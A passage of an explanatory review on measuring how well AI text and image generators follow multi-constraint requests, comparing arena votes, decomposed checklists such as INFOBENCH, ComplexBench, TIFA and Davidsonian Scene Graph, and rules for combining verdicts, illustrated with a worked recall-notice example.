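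Embeddings have trouble with more than swapped roles. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a picture and two short statements about it, one true and one with a single detail changed, such as a chair in place of a sofa. Guessing would be right half the time. Models that compare separate embeddings chose the true statement 70% to 76% of the time, while four generative models scored with VQAScore did so 86% to 90% of the time. Both groups became less accurate at spotting a wrong attribute as the caption listed more attributes, but adding other kinds of detail had little effect. Even a good holistic judge is therefore more likely to miss a wrong colour when a request includes many colours.

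### When the popular system is not the faithful one

People comparing two images can tell who is chasing whom, but they vote for the image they prefer, and faithfulness to the prompt is only one reason to prefer an image. Style also affects ratings of text. *VisionArena* (2024), which ranks models by their conversations about pictures, attributes the high rating of the model InternVL2 largely to the style of its responses.

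Ban and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that runs the arena, compared the arena ratings of 11 image systems with a separate measure of faithfulness. They selected 310 long, demanding prompts from the arena's logs and had Gemini 3 Flash answer about 30 yes/no questions for each. Faithfulness is the share of "yes" answers.

| System | Faithfulness | Faithfulness rank (of 11) | Arena rank (full leaderboard) | Arena rank (among these 11) |
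|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 4 | 29 | 10 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 5= | 21 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.768 | 5= | 14 | 4 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 7 | 27 | 9 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 9 | 22 | 8 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
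| Ideogram 3.0 | 0.523 | 11 | 42 | 11 |

Recraft V4 ranked 29th in the arena but 4th of 11 systems on faithfulness. HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked 15th in the arena, which was 5th among those 11 systems, but 10th on faithfulness. Anyone choosing between the two by arena rank would get HunyuanImage 3.0, which satisfied 61% of the constraints, instead of Recraft V4, which satisfied 79%.

Arena rankings are a rough guide to faithfulness, though they can be far off for a particular system. Ban and colleagues go too far when they write that high arena rankings "fail to predict faithfulness". The same three systems lead both the arena and faithfulness rankings, the same one comes last, and the rank correlation across all 11 is about 0.64. Differences in rank can also exaggerate differences in preference. HunyuanImage leads Recraft by 42 points, which on the usual scale means winning about 56% of votes.

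Ban and colleagues suggest that voters sometimes put looks ahead of detailed compliance. Another possible explanation is that Recraft handles long prompts better than short ones. Prompts in the faithfulness test averaged about 430 words, while the median prompt in a random sample from the arena was under 400 characters. Separating the two explanations would require votes and faithfulness scores on the same images.

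### What professionals agree on

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that, because the same people gave preferences and separate ratings for the same outputs. The 28 participants were professional designers, video editors and other creatives. They compared outputs in pairs and rated each one from 1 to 5 on prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal. The work covered advertising images, brand images, product videos, landing pages and desktop apps, at three stages from first ideas to final corrections.

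The professionals consistently agreed more about prompt adherence than about visual appeal. One found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought the same image looked cheap. Agreement on rankings also depended on whether the outputs had obvious faults. For advertising images, it rose from 0.35 at the first stage to 0.55 at the last (where 1 is perfect agreement), as evaluators paid more attention to things like legible type. For landing pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the last stage, every model was producing pages that worked, and evaluators increasingly chose by taste.

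An overall preference can misrepresent how well a system follows requests. In the final stage for advertising images, Seedream 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Image had almost identical ratings for prompt adherence, 4.00 and 4.03. Seedream was well ahead on visual appeal, 3.90 to 2.97, and on usability. It won 58% of its comparisons and Gemini won 39%. Someone who saw only the win rates might conclude that Gemini was worse at following prompts.

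### Perhaps the user wants the better picture

Defenders of holistic judgment can reply that Arena votes measure the right thing. A person who asks for a poster with thirty details wants a good poster, and may gladly accept a missing lamp if the composition is much better. Looking good is an unstated requirement of the request. Arena voters are well placed to judge this tradeoff because they wrote the request themselves.

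The professionals' behaviour gives this reply some support. Hopkins and colleagues found that the professionals, when judging advertising images, first ruled out those they could not use, then ranked the rest mainly by prompt adherence and used visual appeal to decide close contests. That is a sensible way to weigh failures, and they arrived at it without a formula. But the pattern comes from a small group of experts whose job includes checking work against a brief.

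The reply holds only if the voter noticed the miss. Someone who sees that the lamp is missing and still chooses the picture has made a decision that an evaluator should respect, but someone who didn't notice casts the same vote, and misses are easier to overlook when requests are longer. A manager who picks the better-written of two recall notices without noticing that it gives the wrong deadline, "15 May", has not decided that good prose makes up for the error.

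## The case for breaking the request into questions

A manager comparing two recall notices can overlook a wrong deadline, but is much less likely to miss it when asked, "Is the return deadline 14 May?" Decomposed verification turns each constraint into a question like this and combines the judge's answers into a score, such as the share of "yes" answers.

A checklist for the recall notice might look like this:

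| Question | Response A (no date) | Response B (15 May, in bold) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the notice have exactly three bullet points? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it under 80 words? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the tone formal? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it give a return deadline? | No | Yes |
| Is the deadline 14 May? | Not asked | No |
| Is the deadline in bold? | Not asked | Yes |
| Does it avoid any mention of the supplier? | Yes | Yes |

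The checklist covers formal tone, which IFEval's programs don't, and a judge answering the last question could also catch "our manufacturing partner in Leeds". The manager can see from the answers that Response A needs a deadline and Response B needs its deadline changed. The judge also never has to weigh a wrong date against good prose.

### Eight questions about hotel reviews

Qin and colleagues built INFOBENCH on the idea that evaluators who can't agree on a grade for a partly successful response may still agree on whether it meets a single requirement. One request is for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with a customer number, with a two-sentence summary at the end. They break this request into eight questions, beginning with whether the text includes hotel reviews at all and ending with whether the summary captures their overall sentiment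 and main points. The benchmark has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. An expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second expert had to agree that the instruction was natural and the questions were clear.

To test the idea, three experts assessed five models' responses to 50 of the instructions, first with a grade from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. For each pair of responses, the team recorded which one each expert had scored higher, or whether the two had tied. Agreement among the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.28 with grades and 0.53 with questions, where 1 is perfect. Some of that improvement may come from the order, because the experts had already read and graded every response before answering the questions.

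Three of the eight hotel questions are whether there is a summary, whether it has two sentences, and whether it captures the reviews. The last two don't apply if there is no summary, but INFOBENCH leaves it to the judge to notice that.

### Requests with steps and branches

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, made such relations part of the scoring. Their benchmark, ComplexBench, distinguishes several ways of combining constraints:

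| Composition | How the constraints combine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| And | All apply at once | Summarise the news in bullet points and within 100 words |
| Chain | Tasks follow one another, each with its own constraints | Give the year of the Mona Lisa, then its background, then its impact |
| Selection | A condition decides which constraints apply | Describe a painting in English if it shows an animal, and otherwise in Chinese |
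| Nested | One structure sits inside another | Classify a customer's comment. If it is negative, find the reason, then do one of two tasks depending on that reason |

If the answer to any question is "no", the answers to all the questions that depend on it become "no" as well. In a Selection, every question about a branch depends on whether the response chose the right branch. For example, if a request calls for a description in English only when a painting shows an animal, an excellent English description of the Mona Lisa, which shows no animal, gets no credit for its content. In a Chain, the questions about each task depend on the answers about the task before it.

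People wrote the 5,306 questions for ComplexBench's 1,150 instructions. An AI judge answers most of them, but programs help with questions about counts and keywords. For those, a language model first picks out the part of the response that the question is about, and a program then checks it. For the recall notice, the model would separate the notice from an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" before the program counted the words. This extraction is more precise than the deletions IFEval uses to compute its loose score.

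The researchers compared their scores with people's choices within 500 pairs of responses. Agreement was 0.61 with the dependencies, 0.57 without them, and 0.51 when an AI judge graded each response from 1 to 10. The dependencies therefore seem to capture something about how people weigh failures.

Applying one rule to both Chains and Selections is still questionable. A missing motorcycle can't be blue, but a paragraph on the Mona Lisa's impact can be good even if the response gives the wrong year. Under the Chain rule, the wrong year makes that paragraph count as failed. The paper's main finding is that models do worse on more complicated structures. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 scored 88% on And instructions, about 77% on Chains and on Selections, and 68% on instructions with both. Some of that drop comes from the scoring rule, because one early failure makes later questions count as failed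 too.

Wen and colleagues gave models several versions of the same Selection, each with a condition that made a different branch correct. A model passed a group of versions only if it got every question right in every version, so one that had merely picked a lucky branch would fail. When Selections contained further Selections, GPT-4 passed only 14.9% of the groups.

### Checklists written by experts

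*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,645 test conversations written by experts, each with a checklist of up to 20 criteria. In 402 of them, a single message contains at least six instructions on matters such as tone, length and spelling. In 736, the final response has to follow instructions from earlier in the conversation, and in 507 it has to follow a system prompt. The person who wrote each prompt also wrote its checklist, which makes it less likely that the checklist misrepresents the request. Other people then reviewed the checklist.

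An AI judge checks each criterion separately, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5 passed 77.9% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro passed 74.7%. GPT-5's score is well below its 95.9% on IFEval, partly because the team kept only prompts on which a model had already failed. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the single-message tests but only 73.9% of those with earlier instructions and 72.8% of those with system prompts.

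Surge AI, which supplied the experts, later wrote that leading models had largely mastered constraints of this kind because they were simple, explicit and independent of one another. Its own benchmark, ComplexConstraints, contains harder combinations. One prompt asks for a draft email, with prices and totals, setting out a plan to furnish an office for six people on £3,000. Spending is capped at £500 per person, except for the boss, desk plants don't count towards anyone's individual budget, and one employee has a medical need. No simple program could reliably check such an email, but a judge can work through the 30 criteria one by one.

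Checklists can include requirements that a request leaves unstated but a competent professional would understand, provided that whoever writes the list thinks of them. In a restaurant rota, for example, employees whose religion forbids pork shouldn't have to prepare it.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria, or about 21 per prompt. In June 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4% of the prompts, compared with 38.7% for GPT-5.5 and 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. These results do not include newer models. The scores are low partly because the lists of criteria are long.

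### Questions about pictures

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, applied the method to generated images and automated the whole procedure. One of their prompts is "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean." The procedure is as follows:

1. GPT-3, a language model, picks out the elements of the prompt, such as the dog, the beach and the fact that the dog is wet.
2. It writes two questions for each element, along with the answers that a faithful picture would give. For wetness, these are "Is the dog wet?" and "Is the dog wet or dry?"
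3. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone. The system discards any question on which the two models disagree.
4. A model that can answer questions about images looks at the picture and answers the remaining questions. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

On 800 images, TIFA's correlation with human ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. The comparison somewhat favours TIFA, because raters were told to grade each image on how many elements of the prompt it missed or misrepresented, which is nearly what TIFA counts.

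Cho and colleagues found several faults in automatically written questions. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" combines two facts, so a "no" could mean that the motorcycle is missing or that it is the wrong colour. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?" test the same fact twice, which gives it extra weight. Their Davidsonian Scene Graph therefore requires questions to be atomic (each about a single fact) and unique. Together, the questions must cover everything in the prompt and nothing else, and the system must record which questions depend on others.

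Experts who checked the questions for 30 prompts judged 96.5% of the new method's questions to be atomic and 97.5% to be unique, compared with 78.5% and 65.4% for TIFA. TIFA scores low on uniqueness partly because it deliberately writes two questions about each element.

The method is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired reducing a sentence to simple statements that are each true or false. A language model first lists the objects in the prompt, their attributes, the relations between them, and any features of the whole picture, such as bright lighting. It then turns each item into a yes/no question. Finally, it makes each question about an attribute depend on the question about its object, and each question about a relation depend on the questions about both objects.

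### One prompt through the graph

Ban and colleagues use the same kind of graph. Their instructions to the question-writing model include the prompt "A red cat sitting on a blue chair", which produces five questions. Suppose one image generator draws a red cat on a green chair and another draws a red dog on a blue chair:

| Question | Depends on | Red cat, green chair | Red dog, blue chair |
|---|---|---|---|
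| 1. Is there a cat? | – | Yes | No |
| 2. Is the cat red? | 1 | Yes | No, because of 1 |
| 3. Is there a chair? | – | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Is the chair blue? | 3 | No | Yes |
| 5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? | 1 and 3 | Yes | No, because of 1 |
| "Yes" answers | | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Each picture gets one thing wrong. Without the graph, a judge might look at the red dog and answer "yes" to questions 2 and 5, and both pictures would score four out of five. With the graph, the picture that replaces the cat loses three points, and the one that changes the colour of the chair loses one. These weights follow from the number of questions that depend on each object, so nobody has to set them by hand.

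The drawback is that a mistaken answer to a parent question carries over to the questions that depend on it. Ban and colleagues show the answers to 33 questions about a generated portrait of the Hindu god Vishnu, which was meant to include a peepal tree. Gemini 3 Flash accepted the tree when it received the questions one at a time but rejected it when it received them all together. The rejection also counted as a "no" to the questions about the tree's green leaves and the sunlight filtering through it, which the model had answered "yes" the first time, so the picture lost three points over one disputed answer.

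### Thirty questions for each real prompt

The prompts that Cho and colleagues collected in 2023 are now too easy to distinguish between the best image generators. Nine of the 11 systems that Ban and colleagues tested scored above 0.9 on them. The faithfulness scores compared earlier with arena ranks come from Ban and colleagues' own benchmark, Arena-T2I Hard, which uses prompts that people typed into the arena between January and March 2026. The team chose 310 prompts, favouring the longest ones and those for which Gemini 3 Pro had written the most questions. Each prompt has about 30 questions, and some questions sit at the end of a chain of five dependencies.

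Overall scores ranged from 0.523 to 0.855, with Gemini 3 Pro Image scoring highest. The detailed answers also show where each system is strong or weak. For example, HunyuanImage 3.0 dropped to 0.471 on prompts that mainly test text in the image, and Recraft V4 came first on portraits.

One Gemini model wrote the questions, another answered them, and a third ranked first, which might cast doubt on the ranking. To test whether the question writer mattered, Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new lists. Every system's score fell by between 0.05 and 0.09, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. Grok Imagine moved ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Image, 0.803 to 0.802. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on which model wrote the questions, although the same Gemini model answered them both times.

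The scores depend on the list of questions, so a score of 0.855 means little without that list. The paper attributes the fall to GPT-5.4 writing more questions, about 43 per prompt, but a longer list doesn't by itself lower the share of "yes" answers. The extra questions must have been harder, perhaps because they covered finer details. It is unclear how much longer the new lists were, because the paper puts the average for Gemini's lists at about 10 in this test and about 31 elsewhere.

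The test also covered only the 243 prompts for which both sets of questions could be scored. On a single prompt, the two sets agreed less closely on which systems did better, with an average correlation of 0.67. A developer ranking systems over hundreds of prompts can tolerate that, but the score for a single picture may depend too much on who wrote the questions.

### When the list is wrong

A judge can answer every question correctly and still produce a bad score if the questions are bad. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes ways to deliberately spoil good criteria, and they are easy to apply to questions about the recall notice. "Is the deadline correct?" omits what the deadline should be. "Is the notice formal and under 80 words?" has no clear answer if the notice is formal but too long. "Does the notice say 'no later than 14 May'?" would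 make the judge fail a good notice that says "by 14 May".

Real lists contain similar faults. The Vishnu prompt contradicts itself by asking for the god to be both standing and sitting on a throne. The list includes a question about sitting but none about standing, so the model that wrote it dropped one of the conflicting requirements without flagging it. The list also has one question about whether there are eight arms and two more about whether there are four on each side. A single missing arm therefore fails two questions, plus any that depend on them.

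*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the quality of a checklist matters. AI judges were asked to pick the better response in each of 1,147 pairs, sometimes using a checklist written by a model and sometimes one written by people. The judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with the human checklists. Models were good at checking explicit instructions but often missed requirements that a request only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the user doesn't mention them.

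The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for difficult pairs, including some in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. A model could probably write an adequate list of questions for the six stated constraints on the recall notice. It would be less likely to include a question about whether the notice invents an injury.

One remedy is to restrict what a model can put on the list. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026), which scores the work of AI agents, requires an exact quotation from the task for every checklist item. The list is also final before anyone sees an agent's work, so nobody can tailor it to a particular result. Requiring quotations should prevent invented requirements, but a model can still skip a sentence of the task. It also makes implied requirements harder to include,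 since a request for a walking tour may include nothing about rest breaks to quote.

Mehta and colleagues rely on more careful writing instead. Their experts first restate what the user wants and why. Suppose someone fluently summarises an economics article they are reading in Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A list based only on the words "improve my Spanish" could reward a response that offers beginner's vocabulary.

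The experts then test each criterion on an AI judge. They grade a sample response by hand and check that the judge agrees. Then they change the response so that the correct verdict is reversed, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion said that a poem should avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart". The experts rewrote the criterion to specify repeated consonants at the start of stressed syllables, and the judge then gave the right verdict on both versions of the response.

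Mehta and colleagues also disagree with Cho and colleagues about how small a question should be. Cho and colleagues want each question to cover the smallest possible unit of meaning, while Mehta and colleagues want the smallest *meaningful* unit, because splitting further can give credit to answers that are confidently wrong. Small questions make it easier to find the fault in the recall notice, but they can also make the notice look better than it is. If the checklist asked separately whether the deadline was in May and whether it was on the 14th, Response B would get a point for the month. Even the seven-question list above gives Response B two points for its wrong deadline.

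### Faults that nobody asked about

A checklist also misses any problem that its questions don't cover. Cho and colleagues give the example of a sign that should say "no dogs". When asked whether the sign said "no dogs", the answering model said yes, but people said no because they took the question to mean that the sign should say only that. Ban and colleagues tell their question-writing model not to ask about anything that isn't stated or implied in the prompt, so an extra person in the background wouldn't usually lower a picture's score.

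Contradictions between parts of an output can go undetected in the same way. A recall notice could tell customers in the first bullet to stop using the kettle immediately, say in the second that it is safe to use, and still get a "yes" on all seven questions.

Supporters of checklists can reply that the missing questions should be added. The list for the notice could include "Do the bullets agree with one another?" and "Does the notice contain any claim the manager did not supply?" Ban and colleagues already write a second list of questions about a picture's appearance, such as whether the cat and the chair look naturally integrated. Rewording a question can also solve some problems. "Is the person on the phone happy?" would catch the swapped moods in Lin and colleagues' example.

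This is a good reply to any particular example, but the judge has to consider the whole notice to decide whether the bullets agree, so the broadest questions bring back some of the holistic judgment that the checklist was meant to replace. These questions also help only with the kinds of fault that somebody anticipated.

### Who pays for a good list

Expert checklists take a lot of work. For ComplexConstraints, one expert drafted each prompt with a sample response, an expert wrote the criteria, and a second expert reviewed them. A senior reviewer settled disagreements. Qin and colleagues say that writing instructions by hand limited the size of INFOBENCH, and suggest automating the work.

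Writing the questions is easier to justify for a benchmark, because evaluators can reuse them for every model they test. Answering the questions is also much cheaper than writing them. When Qin and colleagues graded five models on 50 instructions, the three human experts cost $1,416 and needed 24 hours in total. GPT-4 cost $19.40, took an hour, and matched the experts' majority answer 89% of the time.

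The shop manager, by contrast, can't justify hiring an expert for one kettle's recall notice. A model can draft the list in seconds, but it may leave out what the manager didn't think to say. The manager can correct the draft, and knows better than any outside expert what the notice has to achieve. He et al. used the same advantage when they had each prompt's author write its checklist.

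## Averages, all-or-nothing rules, weights and dependencies

Evaluators can disagree about the score even if every verdict is correct. They have to turn the verdicts on the recall notice's six constraints into one number, then combine the numbers from many requests, and sensible rules for doing this give very different results.

### Averaging over constraints or over requests

The simplest score for a response that meets m of n constraints is m/n. There are two common ways to extend this to a benchmark of k requests. The pooled average, which is the constraint-level pass rate, adds up everything before dividing:

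pooled average = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

The per-request average works out the share for each request and then averages the shares:

per-request average = (m₁/n₁ + m₂/n₂ + … + mₖ/nₖ) / k

Suppose a system meets 0 of 2 constraints on one request and 10 of 10 on another. Its pooled average is 10/12, or 0.83, while its per-request average is 0.50. If it instead meets both constraints on the first request and none on the second, the pooled average drops to 0.17 and the per-request average is still 0.50. Pooling weights each request by its number of constraints.

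Qin and colleagues use the pooled average on INFOBENCH, which they call the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR). Their 248 hard instructions average 6.29 questions each and their 252 easy ones average 2.74, so the hard half supplies 69% of the questions. A model that met 90% of the requirements in every easy instruction and 70% in every hard one would score about 76% with pooling and 80% with averaging per request. Pooling gives harder requests more weight, which may be a good idea, but it does so only because they needed more questions.

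The two averages are also easy to confuse. *When Thinking Fails* (2025), a study of reasoning models, uses the per-request average on the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, where the number of questions per instruction ranges from about three for the simplest Selections to more than six for nested Chains. Its scores are not directly comparable with pooled ones.

### Requiring everything

An all-or-nothing rule gives a response 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. If each verdict s is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the score for one request is a product:

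all-or-nothing score = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

An all-or-nothing rule multiplies the verdicts on a response's constraints, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Averaging these scores over a benchmark gives the task-level pass rate. Many benchmarks report both this rate and an average of the individual verdicts, but summaries can fail to distinguish the two. For example, *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) classifies benchmarks by how they combine verdicts and lists IFEval under "average", although IFEval reports both.

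On the recall notice, Response A, which has no deadline, scores 4/6 under a flat average, and Response B, which gives 15 May in bold, scores 5/6. Both score zero under the all-or-nothing rule.

### Making one verdict depend on another

A dependency rule changes the verdicts before anyone averages them. If bold type depends on the deadline, the verdict on bold type becomes:

adjusted verdict on bold type = verdict on bold type × verdict on the deadline

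Response B loses its point for bold type because the date in bold is wrong, so both responses score 4/6.

This result depends on what counts as the parent and on whether a constraint that no longer applies counts as failed or drops out of the total. If bold type depends only on whether the notice gives *a* deadline, B keeps the point and scores 5/6. If constraints that no longer apply drop out, both responses score 4/5, which is higher than A's original score. Dropping them therefore reduces the penalty for failing a parent with many dependents, because the total shrinks along with the number of points. Counting them as failed increases that penalty.

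### Weighting the constraints

The shop manager cares more about the deadline than about the number of bullets. A weighted score can reflect this by giving each constraint a weight w:

weighted score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A weighted score requires someone to choose the weights. In *TOWER*, Ziems, Zhang and Jiang (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo arrange each set of INFOBENCH questions in a tree, with the most basic requirements at the top. "Is the generated text a letter?" might sit above a question about whether the letter is warm and supportive. A question's weight is 1 divided by its level, so first-level questions count fully, second-level questions count half, and third-level questions count a third. Unlike a dependency rule, this weighting doesn't change the verdicts, so a response can still earn credit for a lower question after failing the one above it.

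Four students ranked the questions by importance, and their rankings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.74. The tree weights had a correlation of 0.72 with the students' rankings, compared with 0.28 when GPT-4-Turbo directly rated each question's importance from 1 to 5. Llama 3 70B ranked second of seven models with equal weights (82.7) but fourth with tree weights (79.3).

Asking people which whole response they prefer is a more direct test. Ziems and colleagues picked the cases in which DRFR and the tree weights differed most, and asked annotators which response was better. The annotators agreed with the tree weights 68% of the time, which is better than guessing, but the weights mattered most in these cases.

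The tree also weights constraints by how they depend on each other, without accounting for what happens to a customer if the output gets one wrong. In the recall notice, bold type would sit below the deadline, but the deadline and the word limit would probably both sit at the top with equal weights.

### The price of failing a core constraint

Any weighted sum allows compensation, meaning that a response can make up for a failed constraint by satisfying others. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* measures how much compensation a checklist allows. Its "failure score retention" is the highest score a response can keep after failing exactly one core criterion and meeting everything else. When all the weights are positive, the formula is:

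failure score retention = 1 − (smallest weight on a core criterion / sum of all weights)

Lower retention is better, because it means every core failure removes a large share of the score. Suppose the manager regards two constraints on the notice as core: giving the correct deadline and not naming the supplier. With six equal weights, retention is 5/6, or 0.83. If the manager triples the weight of the deadline, a wrong date leaves only 5/8 of the score. But the supplier constraint now carries a smaller share of the total weight, so naming the supplier leaves 7/8 and retention rises to 0.88.

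The researchers applied the measure to 60 checklists that experts had written for professional and programming tasks. Five AI-simulated experts decided which criteria were essential. Retention averaged 0.950, so a response could fail an essential criterion and still keep about 95% of the score on average. The essential criteria together carried 83.5% of the weight, but each criterion in a long list carries little weight by itself. For example, a list of 20 equally weighted essential criteria would have a retention of 0.95.

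In 10 of the 48 checklists where the researchers could compare the weights with the simulated panel's judgments, criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. Real experts might have disagreed with the panel in some of these cases.

### Rules for critical constraints

A critical-item rule limits compensation by treating some constraints as indispensable. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CFBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 Chinese-language requests, label each constraint as primary or secondary. The average request has 4.24 constraints and 1.84 primary requirements. Their rule works as follows:

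1. If the response misses any primary constraint, it scores 0.
2. Otherwise, calculate 0.5 + 0.5 × (share of secondary constraints met).
3. If the result is above 0.8, the response scores 1. If not, it scores 0.

In practice, a response has to meet every primary constraint and more than 60% of the secondary ones. One example asks for an introduction to two language models, with one primary constraint and three secondary ones. Two sample responses each meet three of the four constraints. One misses a secondary constraint, scores 0.83 at the second step and passes, while the other misses the primary constraint and fails.

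The threshold of 0.8 came from user feedback. When experts rated a small model's responses, their chance-corrected agreement with the priority scores was 0.77. This is encouraging, but it reflects both the AI judge's verdicts and the rule.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that users tolerate a missed secondary constraint more readily when a request has many constraints. They infer this from how the priority score changes with the number of constraints, but the formula would produce some of that pattern by itself. For example, a response that misses one of two secondary constraints scores 0.75 and fails, while a response that misses one of three scores 0.83 and passes. Testing whether users' tolerance changes in the same way would require asking them.

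Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) wanted to give credit for unfinished work in *PPT-EVAL*, a benchmark of 120 tasks in which an AI agent creates or edits PowerPoint slides. They started from a rule in an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2. Under that rule, the score is zero if any critical criterion scores zero. If all the critical criteria are met, the score is the average of the non-critical ones. One task asked for a new circle labelled "vCPU4" in a diagram, along with related changes. An agent added the circle but put it in the wrong place and didn't update a second diagram, and it scored zero under the rule.

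PPT-EVAL instead uses the average of the critical criteria as the main score and subtracts a limited penalty for the others:

score = max(0, critical average − 0.3 × (1 − non-critical average))

An agent that meets every critical criterion can lose at most 0.3 on the others. For a complicated task, the benchmark arranges criteria in a tree and applies the formula at each branch.

To compare these rules on the recall notice, suppose again that the deadline and leaving out the supplier are the two critical constraints. The last column scores the draft from earlier that has the right date but runs to 82 words:

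| Rule | Response A (no date) | Response B (15 May, in bold) | 82-word draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat average | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average with the dependency | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TOWER's tree weights | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| CFBench's priority rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mind2Web 2's rule | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| PPT-EVAL's capped penalty | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The manager would send the 82-word draft and neither of the others. The flat average and the tree weights don't distinguish it from the notice with the wrong date, and the all-or-nothing rule rejects all three. The three critical-item rules clearly separate the 82-word draft from the others, but only because somebody decided beforehand which constraints were critical. None of the seven rules scores Response B below Response A, because none deducts extra for a wrong answer.

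### Whether finer weights help

More elaborate weighting may not be worth the effort. Qian, Chen and colleagues, in *From Structure to Validity* (October 2026), kept the criteria and the verdicts fixed and changed only how they combined them. They measured how often the resulting scores picked the better of two responses:

| Way of combining verdicts | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
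|---|---|---|
| Importance weights on a flat list | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Weights passed down a tree | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Flat list with an additional weighting scheme | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Tree with the additional scheme | 72.5% | 71.3% |

Neither the tree nor the additional scheme brought a consistent gain. Qian and colleagues conclude that the design of the criteria matters more than how the scores are combined.

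The finding does not cover weights versus no weights, because the flat list was already weighted by an AI model's ratings of each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. It also does not cover all-or-nothing or critical-item rules, because all four methods add up points. In many pairs, one response is better on most criteria and wins under any reasonable weighting. This may be why TOWER's weights did better in a test limited to the cases where they made a difference. Adding dependencies, as Wen and colleagues did, also improved agreement with people only modestly.

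### What happens as constraints accumulate

The choice between an average and an all-or-nothing rule matters more than the choice among weights, and it matters most for long requests. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, built a benchmark to measure this. They begin with a simple request, such as "Recommend 5 films to me", and add one constraint at a time: the films must be Chinese, then they must date from before 1990, and so on up to five constraints. They report three figures:

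- The soft satisfaction rate is the share of constraints met at each level. Every request at a given level has the same number of constraints, so the pooled and per-request averages are identical.
- The hard satisfaction rate is the share of requests at that level on which the response meets every constraint.
- The number of consistent satisfaction levels is how many levels in a row, starting from the first, a model passes completely. A model that passes levels 1, 2 and 4 but fails level 3 gets 2.

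In 2023, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 passed about three levels in a row on average.

*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) applies the soft and hard rates to 495 programming tasks. It concludes that models often satisfy constraints in isolation but fail to integrate them. A hard rate that falls as constraints are added is not enough to show this, because it would fall even if the model had no difficulty combining them. A model that met each constraint 90% of the time, regardless of the others, would fully satisfy 90% of requests with one constraint but only 59% of requests with five.

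COMPLEXIF, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues published in November 2026, helps separate these explanations. They took requests from existing benchmarks, removed any demands about the form of the output, and had an AI model play a user who discusses the topic over several turns. They then added constraints to those turns. A strong model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, played the assistant and had up to eight attempts at a final response. They kept a task only if at least one attempt met every constraint.

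This filter removes tasks with contradictory or impossible constraints, so a low score can't be blamed on them. It left 1,245 tasks checked by programs, after some rebalancing, and 1,471 tasks checked mainly by AI judges. Xu and colleagues then tested 14 models on the final response in each conversation. These are the averages for the tasks checked by programs:

| Constraints in the task | Number of tasks | Constraints met | Tasks with every constraint met |
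|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 573 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 457 | 40.1% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 215 | 37.6% | 12.5% |

When tasks had three constraints instead of one, the share that models completed fell by well over half, but the share of individual constraints they met did not fall. Most models' pass rates dropped to about a third of their single-constraint level, whether that level was 16% or 41%. The two Gemini models' rates dropped to about half. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the decline, since conversations of ten turns were no harder than conversations of four, and models met early constraints as often as late ones.

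The steady constraint-level rate may be partly due to the filter. A very hard constraint is less likely to pass the filter with two others than on its own, because one attempt has to satisfy all three. The longer tasks may therefore contain easier constraints, which could hide a real decline in how well models handle each one. A better test would compare the same constraints alone and in combination, which FollowBench's design comes closer to doing.

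### Whether failures come together

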